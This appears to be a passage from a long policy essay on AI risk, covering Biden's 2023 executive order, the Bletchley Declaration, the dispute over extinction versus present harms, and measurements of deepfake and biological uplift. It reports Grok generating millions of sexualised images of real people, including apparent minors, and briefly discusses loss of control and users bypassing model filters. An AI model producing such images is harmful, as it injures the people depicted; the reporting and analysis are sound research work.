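The order set provisional thresholds for computing power to define which models it covered. A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so it could cover large biological design tools even though they are much smaller than chatbots. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too. Running at full speed, such a cluster would pass the general threshold in less than 12 days. Image generators like Stable Diffusion had been trained with far too little computing power to be covered.

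A second part of the executive order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Agencies that fund biological research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. A laboratory with no federal money could still buy elsewhere. The executive order also commissioned studies of how AI might increase biological risk, but left experts to decide how to compare the risk with and without AI tools. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked what framework they would use for this comparison, which measures AI's marginal risk.

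The order mostly required reports and guidance on faked media. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to label synthetic content, detect it, trace its origin, and prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance would follow, and then instructions for federal agencies to label what they published. None of this required private companies to label anything or gave people shown in fake images a right to have them removed.

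President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. This removed the basis for the reporting duty, and the Commerce Department had not finished the permanent rule it proposed in September 2024. The plan for agencies to label their own content also ended, although the technical reports they had already published stayed available. The DNA screening framework did not end with the order because the science office had issued it as a separate document in 2024. In May 2025 Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He asked for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same adjectives Biden had used. Screening was by then part of a policy on dangerous biological research, mainly gain-of-function work, and no longer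 part of an AI policy.

### "Existential to whom?"

Two days after Biden signed the order, Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. She was in Britain for the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the White House transcript, she begins with cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She says people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She accepts the label, although ten million deaths would be less than 1 per cent of the world's population.

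She then turns to threats that are already causing harm and that, to many people, "also feel existential". Her examples are an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asks whether each case is not existential for the person concerned, and whether a flood of disinformation is not existential for democracy. She concludes that AI safety has to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

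"Existential" has two senses here. Bostrom's technical sense concerns humanity as a whole. In the personal sense, a threat is existential for someone if it could destroy their life as they know it, including their work, relationships and safety. The White House drew this distinction in a background note for journalists, which Bilbassy-Charters (2023) included in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. According to the note, Harris often asked "existential to whom?" The note describes catastrophic risks as existential to humanity, and present harms as ones that "can feel existential to individuals". It also describes her opponents as wanting governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats.

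Harris's argument against that position is good. The woman in her example faces the loss of nearly everything that matters to her, and that loss is no smaller because something might one day kill millions of other people. Her harm is also certain, while the pandemic is hypothetical. If a threat deserves a government's attention because of what it does to its victims, the threat to this woman deserves it too. Harris also avoids the weakness in the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, because she treats the woman as mattering for her own sake, whether or not her case is connected to extinction.

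Harris's argument does not show that the two threats are equal in scale. Both can be crushing in Bostrom's sense, but they differ enormously in scope. The personal sense of "existential" covers only how badly each victim suffers. Comparing the total harm would also require the number of victims and the probability of an attack, and Harris gave neither because she asked only that governments deal with both threats. Her speech is therefore not a basis for deciding how to divide money or staff between them, and anyone who quotes it as proof that deepfakes are an existential risk is using "existential" in a different sense from hers.

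If the word is used this broadly, it also covers a car crash or a house fire, which can end a person's life as they know it, and it no longer distinguishes the risks from which humanity could never recover. Her question about democracy is different, because a permanent, worldwide loss of democracy might count as an existential catastrophe even in the technical sense. Political disinformation, unlike a sexual deepfake, might therefore qualify as an existential risk.

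She said technology companies would create tools to help consumers tell whether audio and visual content was AI-generated. These tools might help voters, but they would do little for the woman with the abusive partner, who already knows the photographs are fake.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On the day of the speech, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The governments first mention faked media in a paragraph on AI in daily life, after a list that includes human rights, fairness and privacy. They note "the potential for unforeseen risks" from AI's ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. Chesney and Citron had described most of those risks in detail five years earlier, so "unforeseen" is a strange word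 to use. The governments do not mention sexual images.

Biology appears in the next paragraph, on frontier AI, where the governments say that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from problems in keeping AI under human control. They are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". They treat biotechnology as a field in which misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, could itself be the danger, and disinformation as an existing problem that AI may make worse. They do not rank the two by severity.

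The governments then acknowledge a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They do not say how many deaths would count as catastrophic or which of the dangers could cause them. The Declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it imposes no duties on companies. The governments promised to cooperate on research and testing, but each could still classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The summit also led to a "State of the Science" report under Bengio, which a minister announced to the UK Parliament. That report grew into the International AI Safety Report.

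Most people probably met the Declaration through summaries, which dropped its distinction between fields where AI could be misused and problems it could amplify. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), listed "cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation risks" together as a particular concern. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that the agreement outlined "three key areas of risk", and listed the same three.

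## 2023 to 2025: the dispute over present harms and extinction

Harris wanted governments to deal with threats to individuals and threats to humanity together. Many researchers who studied AI's existing harms doubted that governments would do both. They argued that warnings about extinction would draw attention, money and lawmaking away from people AI was already hurting, including the women shown in sexual deepfakes. This distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it, but in 2023 hardly anyone on either side looked for any.

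### The charge

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the charge within days of the pause letter, in a reply on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded. The four had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations and pointed out that they had already proposed one of them, watermarks for synthetic media. They objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". In their view it did nothing about the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the "explosion of synthetic media" or the concentration of power. The criticism about synthetic media is a little unfair, since the letter recommended watermarks.

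Their better point is that when people talk about AI as a mind that might turn on humanity, they stop asking who built and sold a product, and so who is to blame for its harms. The four wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate.

In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

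Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, develop the second complaint into an argument about conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as profit, tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one, such as public safety. They argue that AI companies are poor guides to the ethics of AI because they profit from it. They cite a finding that authors with industry ties produced 71 per cent more publications on AI ethics than academics did. But those publications cover AI ethics in general, so the figure suggests that industry influences the discussion of bias and privacy too.

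A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Both sides of this dispute also have such conflicts. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used the distraction argument, and Meta had an obvious interest in avoiding rules on its most capable models. On the other side, Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

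Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they press for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing.

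The premises combine public attention, funding and legislation, which can change independently. Warnings about extinction might not change public concern about deepfakes but still influence which bills a legislature has time for. Each effect therefore needs a separate test.

### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about AI's benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that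 the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up probability and severity, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment, the largest, used all the measures. The table gives the average change in rating among people who read about existential threats, compared with people who read nothing. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no figure.

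| What participants rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so many that some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them remained statistically significant. So the headlines made existential harm seem more plausible and, in one experiment, immediate harm as well.

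The result that favours the critics comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less (a difference of −0.42). It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05) and did not recur in the third experiment. The published numbers for the third experiment imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a large drop unlikely. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, omits the mixed result, though it quotes Hoes's careful wording that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

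In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the two about equal in impact. Extinction would be a far larger harm than job losses, so these ratings probably do not measure scale in the way Bostrom's scheme does.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about slower effects, because participants answered after five headlines, not after a year of news coverage. They could also rate one concern higher without rating another lower, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose. Voters' opinions are only one influence on legislators, along with lobbyists, expert advisers, party leaders and the news. *Local US officials' views on the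 impacts and governance of AI* notes that surveys of AI attitudes tend to target the public, experts or elites such as policymakers, and results from one group need not hold for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the experiments similarly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

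### Money

Evidence on funding is much thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on data that an AI governance researcher compiled in late 2023. The researcher disclosed working closer to the extinction side of the dispute.

Groups working on AI's present harms do not appear to have been losing their funders. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over how many years.

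Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before extinction was in the news. Two foundations are a small sample, and nobody knows what they would have given otherwise. Funding for work on extinction may have grown faster over the same period, leaving present harms with more money but a smaller share of the total. None of the recipients works mainly on sexual deepfakes. The data make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they could easily fail to show a slower shift.

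The same researcher found that Google searches for AI ethics and for algorithmic bias had risen since the spring of 2023. In a statistical model of the search data, the effect of extinction talk was mostly indistinguishable from zero, though interest in copyright did seem to fall. The researcher controlled for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else influenced both searches about extinction and searches about the other topics, which is unlikely.

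### Law

Biden's 2023 executive order is evidence against the argument that concern about extinction distracted policymakers from present harms. Besides biology and synthetic media, it covered bias, fraud and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, welcomed how comprehensive it was. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and election interference in September 2023. A year later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, which is close to the opposite of what one would expect if the distraction argument were right.

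Counting topics, however, makes the order look more balanced than it was. A critic could fairly say that it required reporting on catastrophic risk but only a study of deepfakes. The Defense Production Act could also explain this difference, since a national defence law suits weapons far better than image abuse.

The clearest sign of crowding out is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe or extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling harms in those three areas. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves air pollution to others. The comparison works less well for deepfakes, because a victim's images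 can be stored on a server in another country.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) describes a subtler kind of distraction, in which a rule leaves out a present harm because its drafters had a different danger in mind. Governments worried that powerful models might help people make CBRN weapons, so they based reporting duties on computing power. According to the paper, such thresholds in effect exempted existing military uses of AI, including models that companies were adapting for armed forces. The opinion surveys and funding data would not show this kind of omission.

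Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the worry has proved mistaken about both individual opinions and the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, AI ethics and AI safety campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

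Even a real diversion might be justified if the neglected danger were large enough. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, bases his reply to *Nature* on this point. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone, he offers the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in every ten million flights. People who want to set the risk aside therefore carry the heavier burden of proof, and he thinks *Nature* did not come close to meeting it.

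The usual objection is that a big enough imagined disaster could then justify stopping anything. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, though these estimates vary enormously from one expert to the next. His principle is a good reason not to dismiss extinction, but it doesn't show how to split a budget between a small chance of extinction and a harm like sexual deepfakes, which is certain and much smaller. Price wants one community to work on both.

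### Where biological misuse belongs

Most of this dispute weighed deepfakes, bias and job losses against the risk of a machine escaping human control. AI-assisted bioweapons fit neither side, and writers have classified them differently. Jecker and colleagues class pandemics and biological weapons as existential risks that do not involve AI, and complain that people who worry about AI neglect them. *Mind the Gap* treats AI's help with CBRN weapons as speculation that misdirects policy. Swoboda and colleagues count such help as one of two main routes to extinction, along with AI that pursues its own goals. The review *Extinction of the human species* lists faster progress in bioscience as one way AI could lead to a global catastrophe, but links extinction most directly to loss of control.

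They disagree partly because "near-term or long-term" combines several questions that aren't about dates: whether the harm has already happened, how strong the evidence for it is, and whether a person or a machine would be responsible. Sexual deepfakes do harm daily, the evidence is plentiful, and a person is responsible, whereas loss of control hasn't happened, the evidence for it is limited, and a machine would be responsible. A single label worked well enough as long as people compared only these two, because they differ on all three questions.

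Biological misuse resembles loss of control in that nobody has confirmed an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. But the attacker would be a human criminal, as with a deepfake, using chatbots and design software of kinds that already exist. Chin describes the path from a capable model to a CBRN attack as linear and direct, and criticizes most warnings of extinction for never explaining how today's systems would become a threat to humanity. The probability of an AI-assisted attack is highly uncertain, but researchers can already describe the steps and test some of them.

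Arguments against fear of rogue machines therefore do not apply to bioweapons. *Nature* objected to the image of AI as an all-powerful machine, but a chatbot does not need to be all-powerful to help a terrorist. Some sceptics of superintelligence argue that malicious or careless people are the more urgent danger, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to take biological misuse more seriously. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers demanded that companies answer for their products, and that demand would also apply to a developer whose model helped with an attack.

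The answers also explain why the dispute lasted. People who dismiss extinction risk usually do so because they think it improbable or unknowable, and rarely because it lies in the future. Those who worry about it think extinction could come within years or decades. If the two sides agreed on the probabilities, they would have little reason to argue about whether extinction risk distracts from present harms.

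### Decisive and accumulative risk

Swoboda and colleagues argue that concern for present harms and concern for extinction can coexist. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the stronger claim that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, typically a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human survival. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that are each minor add up to a large effect.

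Hendrycks and colleagues had described chains in which one harm leads to the next, but Kasirzadeh's model is more like a network. She borrows from systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to others. For example, a trading error can set off automatic responses across a market, and a failed power station can overload other stations. Feedback can amplify these effects, and past a certain threshold the whole system may change suddenly.

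To show how this could work for AI, she imagines the world of 2040. Several problems have been growing for years:

- Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate so badly that reasoned argument is nearly impossible, and people can no longer rely on a message that seems to come from a friend.
- Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
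- Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival economic blocs have split world trade.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Because years of fakes have eroded trust, people do not believe official messages, old divisions turn violent, and attempts to restore order fail. Errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications make things worse. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

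Deepfakes matter in Kasirzadeh's scenario because they create distrust, which stops people from repairing the damage. Bioweapons play almost no part, since she includes engineered pathogens among the background threats but no one releases one in the final sequence. They also do not fit neatly into her decisive hypothesis, which she defines around superintelligence, because a human attacker could start an equally abrupt pandemic without it.

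The two hypotheses call for different kinds of oversight. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, together with many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across banks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that misinformation and CBRN attacks need different handling, because harm from misinformation compounds over time while a CBRN attack is a single catastrophic event.

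### Objections to the accumulative hypothesis

The most serious problem is the lack of causal evidence. Each link in the 2040 story is plausible, and several have small precedents, but nobody has shown that they combine as the story describes, or that fakes reduce trust enough to stop a country from restoring its power supply. Kasirzadeh acknowledges much of this. She leaves the value of the critical thresholds to other work, says that researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedback, and lists early warning signs as an open question. To the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, she replies that the world is complex too, and that this calls for closer monitoring. However, regulators cannot monitor the approach to a critical threshold until someone has located it.

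The trigger also makes it hard to say how much of the collapse comes from the slow build-up, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The accumulative hypothesis matters only if a society with more trust and a stronger economy would survive the same attack, which may well be true but is only assumed in the story.

Another objection is that societies recover, since humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one place can reach everywhere, and she gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic disrupted almost every country within months, which supports her on speed, but trade, travel and government continued or resumed, which counts against her on recovery. Connections also let countries help each other, for example by sharing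 vaccines, money and spare parts.

The definition may also be too broad. Kasirzadeh limits the outcome to a collapse with no recovery, but she is less strict about causes. She says that only "critically significant" social harms count, but gives no test for identifying them. With enough imagination, nearly any harm that damages trust could qualify, and a category that broad cannot help anyone set priorities. The outcome is also open to dispute, because Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which would exclude a ruined civilisation with survivors.

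Without a test for which harms count as contributing causes, sexual deepfakes are hard to classify. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes deepfakes used for propaganda and impersonation, but no sexual ones. Sexual deepfakes might count as a contributing cause because they arguably drive women out of politics and journalism and so weaken democracy. But one could equally argue that they do terrible harm to the people in them and very little to systems such as the power grid.

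## 2024 to 2026: what has been measured about each harm

Both sides of the dispute over extinction and present harms relied largely on unmeasured probabilities. Starting in 2024, researchers measured parts of the problem, including how many people say they appear in sexual deepfakes and how much a chatbot helps a beginner with biology. These figures need to be compared with a baseline without AI, because faked photographs and bioweapons both existed before it.

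### Six steps for judging what AI adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for finding that baseline. They wrote it for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back once people have downloaded them. To find such a model's marginal risk, an analyst compares it with closed models or with older technology such as web search, in six steps:

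1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 keep an analyst from blaming AI for old dangers, or for dangers that existing defences handle. A chatbot that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little danger, and a spam filter may catch a scam email whether a person or a machine wrote it. But existing defences can also fail. For example, a flood of AI-generated child abuse images could overwhelm the police who investigate real ones.

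Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. They found that only the study on child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. They concluded that none of the others, taken alone, showed that open-weight models had increased the risk, but not that those studies were wrong.

### Different verdicts on images and biology

For NCII, Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps themselves. The makers of these images are mostly individuals or online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures. People had long used Photoshop to make them, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder AI methods. Some defences also existed, such as StopNCII, a non-profit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

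Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk from open-weight models "considerable". A user could adapt a model to produce images of a particular person, bypass its filters, and pass the adapted version to people with no technical skill. Several incidents had already caused clear harm. Defence looked difficult because many of these models run on a laptop or even a phone, but Kapoor and colleagues thought action against models tailored for abuse, and against distribution of the images, was feasible and justified.

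Kapoor and colleagues gave biology much less attention, grading one 2023 study instead of doing their own analysis. That study clearly described the threat that people without training might obtain a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. But it did not examine how such a person would manage without AI, compare the model's answers with what is on the internet, or show that its proposed remedies would work. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two experiments from early 2024 in which chatbots gave no significant advantage over the internet, and suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. They concluded that the research was insufficient.

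The verdicts differ partly because deepfakes had known victims, while no AI-assisted biological attack was known. They also differ because a full analysis usually finds more than grading someone else's paper does. "Insufficient" is also a weaker conclusion than "low", which Kapoor and colleagues did use for the risk from AI that finds software flaws automatically.

None of the method's steps explicitly weighs how bad the worst case would be, so missing evidence counts the same for a fake photograph as for a pandemic. This gap matters more for biology than for images. Real incidents can provide evidence about images, but waiting for them in biology means waiting for an attack. Biosecurity researchers have therefore relied on experiments in which volunteers attempt hypothetical or harmless tasks with and without AI.

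### Counting sexual deepfakes

Bengio and colleagues cite the most direct figure on victims, from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 350 respondents, or 2.2 per cent, said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country of 50 million adults would have 1.1 million victims, so even a small error in the rate matters. The true rate could be higher, because some victims never learn that the images exist and others do not want to say so in a survey. It could also be lower if some respondents were reporting only a suspicion.

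Two other common figures measure audience and proportion, not the number of victims. Fifteen per cent of British adults say they have seen pornographic deepfakes, and one study estimates that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic. The second figure could stay the same even if the number of videos doubled.

Monthly reports about AI-generated content have increased significantly since 2021 in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. This could be because abuse is spreading or because journalists have become more interested in it. Bengio and colleagues find little expert agreement on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how much AI-generated sexual material involving children circulates in schools. One of the studies they cite on schools had 17 participants, all educators in the United States.

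This evidence shows that many people are victims. It does not show how much of the total is due to AI, because nobody has asked comparable groups the same question before and after the tools became common.

### Fraud and elections

Nobody has a reliable total for deepfake fraud either. Companies and individuals often don't report it because they are embarrassed or fear further harm, and the police may not know that a voice on the phone was synthetic. Security companies publish figures on related crimes, such as the 32 per cent rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 quoted by Bengio and colleagues. They think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, but an identity-based attack may involve only a stolen password.

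Experiments give a better idea of how convincing the fakes are. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. An employee who relies on recognising the boss's voice therefore has very little protection, though the figure is not a scam success rate, since a suspicious employee can hang up and call the boss back.

Political deepfakes have so far done less harm than Chesney and Citron feared in 2018. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 that the magazine *Wired* had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during that year's British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

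Both teams could count only the fakes that someone had noticed, so a recording shared in private messages would be missing. Their counts also don't measure the liar's dividend. Still, they are about as close as anyone has come to applying step 4 to elections, and they suggest that AI added little in 2024.

Laboratory studies of persuasion look more worrying. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, people's beliefs about trivia answers shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and by 9 points after they talked to another person. But these were text conversations with willing participants about something few people care about, and a faked video of a candidate works differently. Evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory is still limited.

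### The Grok images

The largest documented burst of sexual deepfakes came from a mainstream product, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Users could ask Grok in a public post to undress someone in a picture, and Grok would post the result publicly.

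*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The best-known estimates came from Conger and colleagues and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provided a third count. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported a much lower early figure from Copyleaks, an AI detection company.

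| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
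| Copyleaks | The stream it observed on 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute |

The first three results are closer than they look. AI Forensics found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, or about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the 41 per cent reported by Conger and colleagues. The Center's figure is higher mainly because it included men and children and used a broad definition that covered anyone in swimwear or underwear.

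Copyleaks's estimate is the low outlier. An estimate of 1.8 million images in nine days is almost 140 a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it watched only part of the output on the day the surge began. It also tried to count only non-consensual images, which is harder. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. This method cannot show whether the woman is real or whether she agreed, so the large totals do not measure consent, which was the subject of most of the outrage.

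The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics reported that 2 per cent of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure covers all images, sexual or not, and relies on age estimates from another AI model.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, had 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more material in days, but these were still images rather than videos. Nobody has published the number of individuals in the Grok images, and one person may appear in hundreds of them.

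"Nudify" apps already existed, so Grok's marginal risk came from making the same ability easy to use, putting it inside a large social network, and delivering the results to an audience that often included the victim. Kapoor and colleagues had identified open-weight models as the main problem, since the developer of a closed model can enforce limits. xAI could have enforced limits on Grok from the start, but it left them weak.

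On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X restricted image-making to paying users, and output soon fell significantly. The following week it barred requests to Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website still allowed sexual content in private. The totals above exclude that private use.

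Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had still not reached a decision in October.

### Labels and detectors

Step 5 of the method concerns how well people can defend themselves, and for deepfakes the results are poor. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised participants' accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent. Both figures are well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests that most people assume a video is real unless something makes them doubt it.

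Software also has trouble detecting deepfakes. Developers usually test detectors on standard collections of real and fake media, but one study found that detectors performed about 50 per cent worse on real-world fakes than on these collections. A detector's advertised accuracy is therefore a bad guide to how it will perform on a newsroom's or a bank's actual cases, though the result doesn't mean that detectors miss half of all fakes. The collections go out of date quickly because deepfake generators keep improving.

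A skilled person can remove watermarks, which are hidden signals that a generator adds to its output, and an open-weight model gives its user more ways to do so. Some engineers instead propose having cameras sign genuine recordings, so that a missing signature becomes the warning. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which several such measures, used together, compensated for each other's failures.

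All of this helps mainly with fraud and political deception, but developers can make sexual images harder to produce by removing sexual material from a new model's training data.

### Biology on paper and on screen

The early experiments on biological uplift tested planning. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had teams posing as attackers plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the plans did not differ significantly in viability. In a study with 100 participants the same year, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy over the internet, which was also not statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited these two experiments.

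A non-significant result can mean that AI makes no difference or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Both experiments also used models that are now very old.

Later models did much better on tests of knowledge. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio published in 2025. Its 322 questions ask what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong, a skill people normally learn by working beside someone who has it. About three dozen expert virologists answered questions in their own areas and averaged 22.1 per cent. The leading AI model at the time scored 43.8 per cent. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent by May 2026, about as well as teams of top virologists.

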